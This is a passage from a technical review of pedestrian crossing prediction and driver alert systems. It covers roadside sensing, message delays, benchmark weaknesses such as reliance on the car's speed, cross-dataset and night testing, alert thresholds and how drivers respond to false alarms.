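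The whole system processes 33 frames a second on a desktop graphics card, fast enough for live video. However, the network receives new averages only every half second, so its predictions change more slowly, and it needs 2.5 s of video before its first prediction. This delay hardly matters for people waiting at a red light, but someone who walks straight through the waiting area could walk 3.5 metres before the system makes a prediction.

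### Simulated crashes and recorded streets

Wei and colleagues, in the California project, aimed to build a complete system, from sensors to warnings. Their design combines two cameras with two LiDARs on opposite corners, and a forecasting network that also takes the state of the traffic light as input. Installing equipment at an intersection requires permits and road closures, so they built a wheeled platform 3.8 metres high to develop the system off the street. Most of their results come from existing recordings of real intersections, and they had not yet installed the system at the intersection they planned to use in Riverside, California.

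Detection worked much better than tracking. Combining the cameras and LiDARs detected over 90% of pedestrians and cyclists in difficult scenes, according to a manual check of the frames. Tracking scored 44 for adults on foot, 18 for children and 14 for wheelchair users, on a scale where 100 is perfect and every missed person, false detection and swapped identity lowers the score.

Wei and colleagues' forecasts of where pedestrians and cyclists would be one second later were off by 3.7 metres on average. A pedestrian walks only about 1.4 metres in a second, so assuming that everyone on foot stood still would probably have been more accurate. They also report that adding the traffic light to the model improved accuracy by 940%. If this means that the error had been about ten times as large before, the earlier model was nearly 40 metres off, and almost any change would have looked like a large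 improvement.

In the collision test, the system missed no collisions, but it gave 22 false warnings for every 12 correct ones. It warned in 22 of every 29 harmless cases. Wei and colleagues consider it appropriate for a safety system to err toward false warnings. However, about two in three of the warnings a driver received would be wrong, and a system that warns this often would catch nearly every collision even if its forecasts were poor.

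Al-Shimaysawee and colleagues tested crash warnings in simulation because recordings of real crashes with LiDAR data are rare. They used 50 simulated crashes, each about five seconds long, recorded by a LiDAR 3 to 5 metres above the ground. Most were between two cars, and only a few involved a pedestrian. The system projects each road user's path at their current speed and direction, and warns if two paths cross, if two road users would come within 2 metres of each other, or if the boxes around them would overlap.

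| How far ahead the system looks | Correct warnings | False warnings | Missed crashes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 37 | 13 | 9 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 2 s | 40 | 17 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| 3 s | 44 | 36 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

Predicting further ahead catches more crashes but adds many false warnings, since people and cars rarely keep the same speed and direction for three seconds. Small differences between the rows are unreliable, because the number of crashes varies from 45 to 49 even though the recordings are the same.

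The method can give false warnings because it checks whether two paths cross at any time within the period, not whether both road users reach the crossing point together. A car that passes the point after half a second and a pedestrian who arrives a second later would still trigger a warning. Al-Shimaysawee and colleagues traced the false warnings at two seconds mainly to noisy tracks and to vehicles that passed close to each other without touching.

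Even the precision of 0.70 is higher than the system would achieve at an ordinary intersection. The recordings all contain crashes, and the system gave 17 false warnings in little more than four minutes of recording. An ordinary intersection can go for months without a crash, so nearly every warning there would be false.

The warnings also came late. Although the predictions extended two seconds ahead, in an approximate manual check the warnings came within about a second before or after the collision. A driver needs 2.8 s to stop from 50 km/h. The simulated scans also lack much of the noise and clutter of a real street.

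*A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (2026) observes that fixed-camera research has focused on predicting intention rather than on full warning systems with stated limits on where they can work. Some cities have deployed systems anyway. In Las Vegas, AI at crosswalks detects body language and eye contact, according to *New AI That Detects Body Language And Eye Contact At Las Vegas* (Chemello, 2026).

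### Getting the prediction to the driver

A roadside prediction can reach drivers through a flashing sign, lights in or above the crosswalk, or a radio message to the car.

The Nevada researchers propose using their predictions to switch on flashing beacons at crossings without traffic lights. Most automatic warning signs switch on when anything enters a fixed detection area, so they flash for people who are only passing by and don't flash for someone who crosses just outside the area. A predictor that follows each person's track could reduce both errors.

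Signs and lit crosswalks work for drivers in cars of any age. But a sign only warns that someone may cross, so the driver still has to find the pedestrian. A lit crosswalk narrows the search to one strip of road but does not show which side the person is coming from. Neither helps a driver who is looking at a phone, and both warn every driver in view, including those who have already stopped.

A radio message can trigger a sound in one particular car. *An Integrated Roadside Sensing and Communication Framework for Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2026) describes two standard types of message. A roadside unit uses a Sensor Data Sharing Message to report the objects it has detected, so the pedestrian does not need to carry a device. A Personal Safety Message describes an individual pedestrian and can come from a phone.

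The roadside unit can send the message to the car directly or through the mobile network. Sending it directly is faster because it skips the network, but the network covers a wider area. LG Electronics demonstrated a combination of the two methods on a 2.6-kilometre route in Gangneung, South Korea, in October 2026, and the warnings included pedestrian collision risk (황, 2026, *LG전자, 교통사고 위험 미리 알리는 통신 기술로 글로벌 시장 공략*, in Korean).

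Wei and colleagues cite round trips of under 0.05 s for direct cellular radio and 5G, and a target of at most 0.1 s from end to end. The radio link is therefore a small part of the total delay:

| Source of delay | Size | Taken from |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next LiDAR rotation | Up to 0.1 s | Ten rotations a second |
| Detection, tracking and collision check | 0.1 s on a laptop | Al-Shimaysawee and colleagues |
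| Majority vote over five frames | 0.2 s | Álvarez-Ossorio Martínez and Margreiter |
| Radio message | Up to 0.05 s | Wei and colleagues |
| Total | Up to 0.45 s | |

This is 0.15 s more than the 0.3 s allowed for an in-car system. If a car travelling at 50 km/h could only just have stopped in time without the extra delay, it would instead hit the pedestrian at 19 km/h. But the roadside system can often start tracking the person several seconds earlier, in which case the extra delay doesn't matter. A flashing sign avoids the radio delay but adds the time the driver takes to notice it.

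Position errors matter more for a radio message than for a sign, because the car has to compare the pedestrian's position with its own. LiDAR measures to within centimetres, but different sensors can give different positions for the same person. Wei and colleagues merge detections from two LiDARs if the detections are up to 0.6 metres apart, which a pedestrian walks in 0.4 s. The car's satellite receiver can easily be 2 metres off. Along the road, that error changes the car's estimated arrival time by only 0.14 s at 50 km/h, but across the road it can make a person on the pavement appear to be in the car's lane.

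The car also moves while the message is on its way, covering more than 6 metres in 0.45 s at 50 km/h, so the message needs a time stamp that lets the car correct for the delay. The roadside LiDAR can avoid the satellite error by tracking the car as well as the pedestrian and sending both positions on the same map. The car must then identify itself on that map, which is harder in dense traffic.

The biggest limit on radio warnings is the number of cars that can receive them. In 2018, when connected cars were mostly part of pilot programmes, the Nevada researchers expected equipped and unequipped cars to share the road for at least another decade. Wei and colleagues note that regulators have since reassigned the frequencies used by the older short-range system, and newer projects use cellular radio, so a car with the older equipment may not receive the newer messages.

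A roadside system that sends alerts to cars can warn only the drivers whose cars can receive them. If it predicts 90% of crossings but only 5% of passing cars are equipped, it can warn the driver in 4.5% of cases. If every new car from today had a compatible receiver and cars stayed on the road for 15 years, half of cars would be equipped after seven and a half years, and the same system could then warn the driver in 45% of cases. A flashing sign at the crossing could reach every passing driver from the day it was installed.

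## Testing whether benchmark accuracy holds on the road

The best crossing predictors reach an F1 of 0.87 on PIE, and reported accuracies for several roadside systems are around 95%. Nearly all of these scores come from test videos that closely resemble the training videos, with the same camera, streets and daylight. Driver alerts matter most in other conditions, when the car is moving fast, it is night, the street is unfamiliar, or the driver has not noticed the pedestrian. Researchers have tested most of these conditions one at a time, and performance usually fell.

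### How fast the car is going

Rasouli and Kotseruba split their PIE test samples by the car's speed and scored two networks on each group using average precision. This is calculated by ranking the samples from highest to lowest predicted risk and averaging the precision at each crosser in the ranking. If two of four pedestrians cross and the network ranks those two first and third, the precisions are 1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83. A random ranking scores about the share of crossers in the group, so the chance level differs between groups.

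| Car's speed | Crossing samples | Chance level | SF-GRU | PedFormer | PedFormer's AUC (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 792 of 1,002 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Up to 5 km/h | 170 of 359 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 5 to 10 km/h | 102 of 364 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| 10 to 20 km/h | 87 of 835 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| 20 to 30 km/h | 79 of 1,206 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 |
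| Above 30 km/h | 25 of 692 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.79 |

PedFormer's average precision fell from 0.95 with the car stationary to 0.16 above 30 km/h. But the chance level also fell, from 0.79 to 0.04, because few people cross in front of a fast car. Average precision would therefore drop steeply even for a network that was equally good at every speed.

The last column removes most of this effect. It estimates the area under the curve that would give PedFormer's score at that share of crossers, assuming that the network's outputs for crossers and non-crossers form bell curves of equal width. On this estimate, PedFormer is only slightly worse above 30 km/h than with the car stationary. If it had been equally good in both cases, it would have scored about 0.26 above 30 km/h instead of 0.16, so the rarity of crossings explains most of the drop.

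The comparison with 10 to 20 km/h is less reassuring, because PedFormer would have scored about 0.55 above 30 km/h if it had kept the skill it showed at the lower speed. Rasouli and Kotseruba suggest that the decline occurs because the car's motion changes how pedestrians move across the image and because people are less predictable when they have to negotiate with a moving car. Another possible reason is that a car travelling at 10 to 20 km/h is often already slowing for the pedestrian.

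The figure for the fastest group is also very uncertain. PIE has about six samples for each crossing pedestrian, so the 25 crossing samples above 30 km/h could come from as few as five people. Only 8% of crossing samples come from a car going faster than 20 km/h, so a network could fail on every one of them and still score well overall.

### Near or far, walking or standing

Distance mattered less than speed. PedFormer's average precision was between 0.86 and 0.90 for pedestrians up to 300 pixels tall in the image, including those under 80 pixels, but dropped to 0.74 for those taller than 300 pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 1.7-metre adult appears taller than 300 pixels within about 6 metres of the camera. Rasouli and Kotseruba saw no clear pattern and suspect that the pixel-height groups differ in other ways.

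PedFormer scored 0.93 for walking pedestrians and 0.82 for standing ones, which Rasouli and Kotseruba took as a sign that standing people are harder to predict. However, 51% of the walking samples were crossings, compared with 18% of the standing ones. After the same correction as for speed, the area under the curve is about 0.92 for walking people and 0.94 for standing people, so standing people no longer appear harder to predict. This is surprising because a standing person's track contains almost no information about what they will do next. The network may be relying on information about the car instead.

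### When the driver's reaction gives the answer away

Suppose a driver doing 40 km/h sees a woman at the kerb and slows down to let her cross. The car is already slowing during the half second of speed data that the network receives, which ends one to two seconds before she steps out. From thousands of such examples, the network learns to associate slowing cars with crossing pedestrians. If the driver is looking at a phone instead, the car stays at 40 km/h, and the steady speed lowers the network's estimate that she will cross, even though the driver now needs an alert.

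A model can score fairly well using only the car's speed, with no information about the pedestrian. Azarmi, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) trained such a model on PIE in *Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction* and got an area under the curve of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.74. Lorenzo and colleagues had obtained almost the same F1 from speed alone three years earlier.

Azarmi and colleagues then measured how much five existing networks relied on each input. They shuffled one input at a time among the test samples, so that a pedestrian might be paired with the car speed from a different encounter, and recorded how far the accuracy fell. To keep the values realistic, they swapped them only between similar encounters, such as two at mid-block or two with a braking car.

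| Shuffled input | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Bounding boxes | 9.1% |
| Car's speed | 5.1% |
| Image around the pedestrian | 4.7% |
| Body pose | 1.3% |

This method probably understates the role of speed. If the researchers swap speeds only among braking cars, every sample still has the speed of a braking car, and the network can still use the shortcut. Swapping speeds among stationary cars changes nothing, because every value is zero.

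The danger is clearer in cases where the shortcut leads to the wrong prediction. Azarmi and colleagues selected crossings in four risky situations and counted how many each network predicted. Every pedestrian in the table crossed in front of the car.

| Situation | Crossings | Found by the worst network | Found by the best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car accelerating | 17 | 2 | 7 |
| Car turning on a green light | 28 | 6 | 13 |
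| Mid-block, within 15 m of the car | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Mid-block, no zebra crossing, car at constant speed | 8 | 2 | 3 |

No network predicted more than half of the crossings in any of the four situations. The samples are small, so 7 out of 17 is compatible with a true recall from 18% to 67%. But the networks were predicting only half a second ahead, which should have been easier than the benchmark task.

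As a remedy, Azarmi and colleagues propose replacing the car's speed with the rate at which the distance between car and pedestrian shrinks:

closing rate = (distance at the start − distance at the end) ÷ time

This only partly hides the car's speed. If a pedestrian is standing still straight ahead and the car covers 5 metres in half a second, the closing rate is 10 m/s, the same as the car's speed. When the driver brakes, the closing rate falls too.

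Removing the speed input is a better test, and it doubled the number of crossings that TrajFusionNet+ missed on PIE. A strict test would also leave out every encounter in which the driver had already slowed down, because braking still shows in how the pedestrian's bounding box grows.

### Whether the answer stays the same

As a car approaches a pedestrian, its system makes a new prediction many times a second, and the benchmark scores each one separately. A network whose predictions keep switching between "will cross" and "will not cross" can therefore score well but be useless to a driver.

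Rasouli and Kotseruba scored predictions per pedestrian instead of per sample. They cut each pedestrian's track into half-second samples about a third of a second apart and counted the pedestrian as wrong if any prediction was wrong. Under this scoring, PedFormer's F1 on PIE fell from 0.79 to 0.65. F1 fell more for the other networks, from 0.79 to 0.51 for BiPed (which forecasts paths and crossings together), from 0.74 to 0.46 for PCPA and from 0.65 to 0.43 for SF-GRU. On JAAD, PedFormer's F1 fell from 0.62 to 0.28.

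PedFormer's errors were concentrated on certain pedestrians. It got 89% of samples right, with an average of between six and seven samples per pedestrian. If the errors had been spread randomly across samples, it would have gotten every sample right for fewer than half of the pedestrians, but it did so for 80%.

Averaging the network's confidence over the whole track classified 91% of pedestrians correctly, which corrected about half of the flawed cases. But the track covers up to two seconds, and a driver cannot wait that long for an alert. A vote over only a few frames, like the five-frame vote in the Munich study, would correct fewer cases.

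The strict count is fair for pedestrians who stay on the pavement, because one wrong "will cross" is enough to set off an alert. It is less suitable for pedestrians who cross, because one wrong "will not cross" may do no harm if an earlier prediction has already alerted the driver. A designer would learn more from two separate figures: the share of non-crossers whom the network flags at any time, and, for crossers, how long before the first step its prediction becomes correct and stays correct.

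Timing made a smaller difference. When Rasouli and Kotseruba gave more weight to predictions made up to three seconds ahead, PedFormer's precision on PIE fell from 0.85 to 0.81 and SF-GRU's from 0.79 to 0.73. PedFormer, the newest of the four networks, dates from 2023, so the results do not show whether accuracy varies less in later ones such as TrajFusionNet+.

### Moving to another dataset

A carmaker cannot retrain its predictor for every city, so the predictor has to work on streets outside its training data. In *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors* (2022), Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues trained eleven networks on PIE, JAADbeh or JAADall and tested each on the other two. They did not use the car's speed as an input because JAAD does not record it as a number.

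Every network did much worse when it was trained on PIE and tested on JAAD, or the reverse, and some did worse than random guesses made in proportion to the share of crossers. The only transfer that worked was from JAADall to JAADbeh, which contains some of the same people. The ranking also changed, with general action-recognition networks doing about as well as networks designed for pedestrians and no network clearly the best.

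Gesnouin and colleagues also averaged the predictions of three copies of each network, each trained on a different dataset. For PCPA, the averaged predictions had an area under the curve of 0.64 on JAADall, compared with 0.86 in the 2021 benchmark. Even this test was easier than an unfamiliar street would be, because two of the three copies had trained on JAAD videos.

Landry and Akhloufi ran a related test in 2026 with the successor to *TrajFusionNet*. They trained each network once on PIE and JAADall together and then scored it on each dataset, again without the car's speed. Their separate test without speed makes it possible to divide the loss into two parts:

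| TrajFusionNet+ | PIE AUC | PIE F1 | JAADall AUC | JAADall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on that dataset, with speed | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Trained on that dataset, without speed | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Trained on both, without speed | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.65 |

On PIE, more than half of the drop in performance comes from removing the speed input. On JAADall, most of it comes from joint training, even though the network had more examples. The extra data would probably have helped if crossings looked the same in both datasets.

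TrajFusionNet+ still did better than the older networks. PCPA reached an F1 of 0.69 on PIE and 0.50 on JAADall. A 2022 network by Yang and colleagues predicted that everyone in JAADall would cross, which gave it a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.20. Its area under the curve was 0.50, the level of chance.

As Landry and Akhloufi argue, scoring one fixed network on several datasets is closer to real use than training a separate network for each. But joint training makes the test easier than the one Gesnouin and colleagues ran, because the network has already trained on videos from both places. A carmaker would want to know how TrajFusionNet+ does on a third dataset, such as PSI, without further training.

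### Whether 30% still means 30%

An alert system compares the predicted probability of crossing with a threshold, so that probability has to be accurate. If a network is well calibrated, about thirty of every hundred pedestrians it gives a 30% chance of crossing will cross.

Gesnouin and colleagues measured calibration by grouping predictions by confidence, comparing each group's average confidence with its share of correct predictions, and averaging the gaps. For example, a group with 80% average confidence and 70% correct predictions has a gap of 0.10.

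Two networks with almost the same ranking ability can have very different average gaps. On JAADall, with the averaged copies, a single-image network had an area under the curve of 0.76 and an average gap of 0.20, while a video network had an area under the curve of 0.74 and an average gap of 0.09.

Correcting the probabilities on familiar data does not solve the problem. Temperature scaling, a common method, adjusts the network's confidence by one number fitted on held-out videos. Of the six methods tested, it had the smallest average calibration gap (0.042) when training and test videos came from the same dataset. When the researchers averaged the copies from all three datasets, its gap was 0.085, larger than that of every other method except an untrained starting point. Between the same two tests, the gap fell from 0.070 to 0.042 for a method that treats the weights in the network's last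 layer as uncertain. Gesnouin and colleagues describe this method as a quick baseline, so it is worth pursuing but is not yet a solution. Starting from a network pretrained on a large collection of sports videos also improved calibration.

### Germany and Japan

A network can fail in a new country because the streets and cameras are different, or because people there cross differently. In *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan*, Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues (2024) studied only the differences in behavior. They used recordings of 60 people in Saarbrücken and 60 in Tokyo who walked across the same virtual street wearing a headset. The cars drove at 30 km/h, 2.5 to 8.5 seconds apart.

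The participants in Japan were more cautious than those in Germany. Their median wait was 12.7 seconds, compared with 9.5 in Germany. They also let more gaps pass, accepted slightly longer ones, and walked a little faster.

The researchers trained small models on data from one country and tested them on data from the other. The models' inputs included how long the person had waited and which gaps in traffic they had already let pass. The table shows the results for a neural network tested on people who were not in its training data.

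| | Trained in the same country | Trained in the other country |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the predicted gap, Germany | 1.13 s | 1.10 s |
| Error in the predicted gap, Japan | 1.03 s | 1.07 s |
| Use of the zebra crossing predicted correctly, Germany | 93.7% | 91.3% |
| Use of the zebra crossing predicted correctly, Japan | 94.5% | 91.7% |

When moved between the two countries, the models lost at most three percentage points on zebra crossings and almost nothing on gaps. The gap result is weaker evidence that the models transfer, because their predictions stayed close to the average gap. That average was about 6 seconds in both countries, so a model that mostly predicts it would do about as well in one as in the other.

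Path forecasts transferred less well between countries. Before the person entered the road, the neural network's forecast was off by an average of about 0.8 metres for people from the country where it was trained and 1.0 metres for people from the other country. The largest error, 2.0 metres, came from a network trained in Germany and tested on people in Japan who crossed away from the zebra crossing. Adding the positions and speeds of the cars at the moment the person stepped out removed most of the loss in accuracy for the models that transferred best.

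The study used no camera, so it did not test detection or video. People's decisions transferred fairly well between two countries with different habits, while the dashcam video networks failed between Toronto and Kremenchuk. This contrast suggests that different cameras, distances and rules for choosing clips may account for much of the networks' failure. Engineers can deal with those differences more easily than with national habits.

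### After dark

Accuracy on the standard datasets doesn't measure how well a predictor works at night. PIE has no night clips, and the 2021 protocol leaves out the three in JAAD. Yet most of the fatal US pedestrian crashes that Zhao and colleagues cite happened at night.

In *NightSteps*, Takken and You (2026) begin to fill this gap with about 70 minutes of night footage from Amsterdam, Tokyo, Hong Kong, New York, Madrid and Buenos Aires. They filmed the Amsterdam footage themselves and took the rest from YouTube dashcam videos. As a first test, they had people and two general-purpose AI models predict which pedestrians would cross.

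| | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 0.80 |
| ChatGPT | 79% | 0.64 |
| Gemini | 60% | 0.43 |

People did fairly well, so the videos contain enough information for a good predictor. However, Takken and You did not test any network trained to predict crossings, and a designer needs that result. The dataset is also easier than real driving on a dark road, because its makers kept only stretches where pedestrians are clearly visible and a standard detector found each person. The test therefore excludes anyone the detector misses, such as a person in dark clothes between two street lamps.

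### Crossings that end in a collision

The public datasets contain ordinary encounters that ended safely. Bai, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested the network from *Gating Syn-to-Real Knowledge for Pedestrian Crossing Prediction in Safe Driving* on 50 clips from DADA-2000, a collection of crash videos. In each clip, the car filming the scene hits a crossing pedestrian. They added 100 pedestrians from the same clips who did not cross. The network uses images and bounding boxes but not the car's speed, and it was trained partly on 3,181 simulated scenes.

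The model's accuracy was 0.92 on PIE and 0.66 on the crash clips, and its area under the curve fell from 0.90 to 0.68. Since 100 of the 150 people in the crash clips did not cross, always predicting "will not cross" would have been right 67% of the time. Even 0.66 may be too high, because Bai and colleagues also list results for six intervals between the end of the video and the moment being predicted, from 0.03 to 1 second, and these range from 0.53 to 0.63.

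The network scored badly on the crash clips because in 86% of them the pedestrian appears suddenly and starts to cross without the usual one to two seconds of warning. To fill the 16-frame observation window for these clips, Bai and colleagues had to include frames from the crossing itself. The network did badly on them even though it was classifying people who were already in the road.

Crash videos that people upload are not a random sample of crashes, so the true share of sudden appearances could be lower than 86%. But when a pedestrian does appear suddenly, a better prediction network in the car cannot help, because the car's camera could not see the pedestrian beforehand. A roadside sensor might help if it can see behind obstacles such as parked vans.

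In *Machine Learning-Based Pedestrian Intention Prediction Models for Collision Warning at Unsignalized Crosswalks*, Cangut and Alver (2026) compared three networks and looked at the crossings they missed in everyday footage. They trained the networks on JAAD and PIE, then adjusted and tested them on PSI, predicting half a second to a second ahead. All three use the pedestrian's movement, and Social-LSTM also uses the movement of people within five metres.

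| Network | Precision | Recall | Missed per 100 crossings | Wrong "will cross" per 100 crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM (recurrent) | 0.80 | 0.89 | 11 | 22 |
| Transformer | 0.78 | 0.86 | 14 | 25 |
| Social-LSTM | 0.85 | 0.84 | 16 | 15 |

Cangut and Alver rank Social-LSTM first because it has the highest F1, but it also missed the most crossings. The BiLSTM's F1 is only 0.005 lower, and it caught about five more crossers in every hundred but made seven or eight more wrong predictions. Each network ran at a single threshold, so the table cannot show whether Social-LSTM would match the BiLSTM's recall at a lower threshold. The transformer's reported F1 of 0.834 is also inconsistent with its precision and recall, which give 0.819.

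The researchers aimed to minimise missed crossings in collision-prone scenarios, but PSI contains encounters from everyday trips. A recall of 0.84 to 0.89 on PSI therefore does not indicate what recall would be in a near-collision. Azarmi and colleagues tested five networks, which identified between 2 and 7 of the 17 people who crossed in front of an accelerating car.

### The checks in order

The early checks need only a new calculation on existing videos, while the later ones need new footage, so a predictor that fails an early check is not worth testing further.

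1. Remove the car's speed from the inputs, and score only the encounters in which the driver had not yet slowed down.
2. Score each speed range separately and give the share of crossers beside it. Measuring recall above 30 km/h to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 different people who cross.
3. Follow each pedestrian through the whole approach. Count the non-crossers whom the network flags at any point, and measure how early it settles on the right answer for the crossers.
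4. Test the network on a dataset from another city, with its weights and its alert threshold unchanged, and check whether the probabilities are still calibrated.
5. Repeat the test at night and in rain, and count the people the detector missed as missed crossings.
6. Test it on near-collisions, with separate results for pedestrians who were in view for at least two seconds and for those who appeared suddenly.

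## Deciding when to alert the driver

Even a network that passes all these checks only gives a probability that each pedestrian will cross, updated many times a second. An alert rule has to use those probabilities to decide when to trigger a sound or a light. A rule that is too strict alerts the driver late or not at all, while one that is too lenient causes so many false alarms that drivers may stop reacting to correct alerts.

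### From a probability to an alert

A basic rule is to alert the driver if the probability of crossing has stayed above a threshold for several frames and the pedestrian's expected path meets the car's.

In principle, the threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is:

threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed crossing)

If a missed crossing is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the system should alert the driver when the probability that the pedestrian will cross reaches 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold drops to 1%. This ratio is hard to estimate, partly because every false alarm may weaken the driver's response to the next alert.

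The probability also has to suit the street. A network trained on data in which 28% of samples are crossings, as in PIE's test set, gives outputs that are far too high for a street where 1% of pedestrians cross in front of the car. A standard correction rescales the odds:

corrected odds = network's odds × (odds of crossing on the street ÷ odds of crossing in the training data)

In this case, the correction multiplies the odds by 0.026. An output of 50% becomes 2.5%, 90% becomes 19%, and 99% becomes 72%. A 50% threshold on the uncorrected output therefore alerts drivers at corrected probabilities as low as 2.5%. The correction assumes that only the share of crossers differs between the street and the training data.

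A persistence rule stops a single bad frame from triggering an alert, but it can miss real crossings if it requires an unbroken run of frames. Suppose a network classifies each frame of a real crossing correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. It will get ten frames in a row right only 35% of the time, but at least eight out of ten 93% of the time. A rule that tolerates a few missed frames therefore works better.

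The path check compares when the pedestrian could be in the car's path with when the car will pass. Suppose the network predicts that a woman at the kerb will step out in one to two seconds, and the car's path starts 3 metres from the kerb and is 1.8 metres wide. Walking at 1.4 m/s, she could be in the path at any time between 3.1 and 5.4 seconds from now. A car that is 4.5 metres long and travelling at 50 km/h could hit her if it is now between 39 and 75 metres away. A closer car will have passed before she arrives, and one further away will arrive after she has left its path.

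The check also prevents alerts when the car is standing still, as it was in 63% of the crossing samples in PIE's test videos. However, it relies on the predicted timing. If the woman steps out immediately instead, a car 30 metres away is on course to hit her, although the check had ruled out a collision.

### How many alerts would be wrong

PedFormer has a precision of 0.85 and an F1 of 0.79 on PIE's test set. Its recall follows from these two figures:

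recall = F1 × precision ÷ (2 × precision − F1) = 0.74

In 1,000 test samples, 280 are crossings, and the network correctly predicts about 207 of them. Its precision is 0.85, so it also wrongly predicts a crossing in about 36 of the other 720 samples, a false-positive rate of about 5%.

On a street where 10 of 1,000 pedestrians cross in front of the car, the same network would give about 7 correct alerts and 50 false ones. Only one alert in eight would be correct, even though the network performs as well as it did on PIE. For half the alerts to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to drop from 5% to 0.75%.

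This calculation assumes that both rates carry over to the street, which is doubtful. Recall is probably lower when the car is moving fast. The 5% is also a rate per prediction, and PedFormer made six or seven predictions per pedestrian in that test. If its errors were spread randomly, about 28% of the people who did not cross would trigger at least one alert, which makes about 280 false alerts instead of 50. Its errors cluster on certain pedestrians, so the true number should be lower. Many people on an ordinary pavement are also far from the kerb and easy to classify, and the path check removes some of the remaining false alerts.

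Designers need to measure false alarms in ordinary driving, because crash and near-miss clips give misleading rates. Sapundzhi (2026) tested a prototype collision warning on 2,844 sequences from dashcam collision material. The prototype had a recall of 91%, but automated scoring gave it a false-alarm rate of at least 76%. Sapundzhi considers that rate unreliable because most of the clips show near-misses, and the scoring counted justified warnings about them as false alarms.

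### What a stricter rule costs

The table shows the estimated effect of raising PedFormer's threshold on the same street, again assuming that its outputs for crossers and non-crossers form bell curves of equal width.

| False-positive rate | Correct alerts | Missed crossings | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7 | 3 | 50 |
| 1% | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 8 | 1 |

To make most of its alerts correct, the system would have to miss about eight crossings in ten.

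A higher threshold also delays the alerts that remain. Suppose the estimate for a woman walking towards the kerb rises steadily from 20% to 90% over two seconds. Raising the threshold from 50% to 70% delays the alert by 0.57 s, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 8 metres.

A persistence rule adds a fixed delay to the alert. The last column of the table below gives the impact speed for a car that was travelling at 50 km/h and would have stopped just short of the pedestrian without the delay.

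| Frames required at 30 a second | Added delay | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in a row | 0.07 s | 13 km/h |
| 10 in a row | 0.30 s | 27 km/h |
| 30 in a row | 0.97 s | 49 km/h |

Requiring a crossing prediction in three consecutive frames before alerting the driver adds little delay and keeps brief flickers in the output from triggering alerts. Requiring thirty frames uses up nearly all the braking time and may not remove many more false alarms, because consecutive predictions from a 16-frame window share 15 frames. A network that misclassifies a pedestrian in one frame will usually misclassify the same person in the next.

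### How drivers respond to wrong alerts

The effect of a wrong alert depends on whether the driver can tell what caused it. *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (Lees and Lee, 2007) tested this in a simulator with 64 drivers and a warning system for collisions with other vehicles. One group received warnings only for five real hazards. Two other groups received twelve extra alarms each. In one of these groups, the extra alarms came with a visible event that turned out to be harmless, such as a car manoeuvring into a parking space, while in the other they seemed to come at random. A fourth group had no warning system.

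| | Extra alarms with a visible cause | Extra alarms at random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of extra alarms at which drivers braked | 82% | 35% |
| Average loss of speed | 12 km/h | 1 km/h |
| Trust in the system, from 1 to 5 | 3.8 | 2.5 |

Unneeded alarms with a visible cause did not reduce drivers' trust, compared with the 3.3 rating from drivers whose system gave no unneeded alarms. When a real hazard appeared, drivers who had heard alarms with a visible cause braked more often than any other group, while those who had heard random alarms slowed down less and swerved more often.

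Crossing predictors will produce both kinds of wrong alert. The driver can tell what caused the alert if a man strides up to the kerb and stops, but not if the detector mistakes a litter bin for a person. The 50 false alerts in the example would therefore harm trust less if most of them concerned people who looked as if they might cross. Even then, a driver who slows by 12 km/h for no reason may surprise the driver behind.

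Distracted drivers with any version of the system released the accelerator sooner at real hazards than distracted drivers without one, even if they had heard random alarms. No version made a measurable difference at the one sudden hazard, a parked car pulling out.

*Evaluating the Impact of Warning Modalities and False Alarms in Pedestrian Crossing* (2024) tested 48 drivers in a full-scale simulator, with two false alarms about pedestrians in each drive. About 20% of the drivers braked at the false alarms, and one stopped completely. Seven said they trusted the system less, and three ignored alerts.

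### Alerts that come too early or too late

An earlier alert gives the driver more time but is more often wrong. Large, Harvey and colleagues built this trade-off into an experiment in *Exploring the Relationship between False Alarms and Driver Acceptance*. Twenty-four people drove at 40 km/h along a simulated high street, and five pedestrians per drive walked up to the road. Alerts came two, three, four or five seconds before the possible collision. One in five pedestrians stopped at the kerb in the drives with two-second alerts, and four in five stopped in the drives with five-second alerts.

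Large, Kim and colleagues analysed the same drives in more detail in *Investigating the Effect of Urgency and Modality of Pedestrian Alert Warnings*. The last three columns of the table show how many seconds before the possible collision the drivers began to brake.

| Time of alert | False alarms | Trust, out of 10 | Braking, no alert | Braking, sound | Braking, sound and head-up display |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
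| 2 s | 20% | 6.2 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 3 s | 40% | 6.9 | 1.56 | 1.73 | 1.71 |
| 4 s | 60% | 7.0 | 1.87 | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| 5 s | 80% | 6.6 | 2.28 | 2.85 | 3.14 |

Braking times without an alert also vary between the rows because the pedestrians walked more slowly in the drives with earlier alerts, and so were visibly approaching for longer. The useful comparison is therefore within each row. Compared with no alert, drivers braked 0.06 s earlier when a sound came at two seconds and 0.57 s earlier when it came at five. They also braked more gently after early alerts, and stopped an average of 18 metres from the pedestrian with five-second alerts and 6 metres with two-second alerts.

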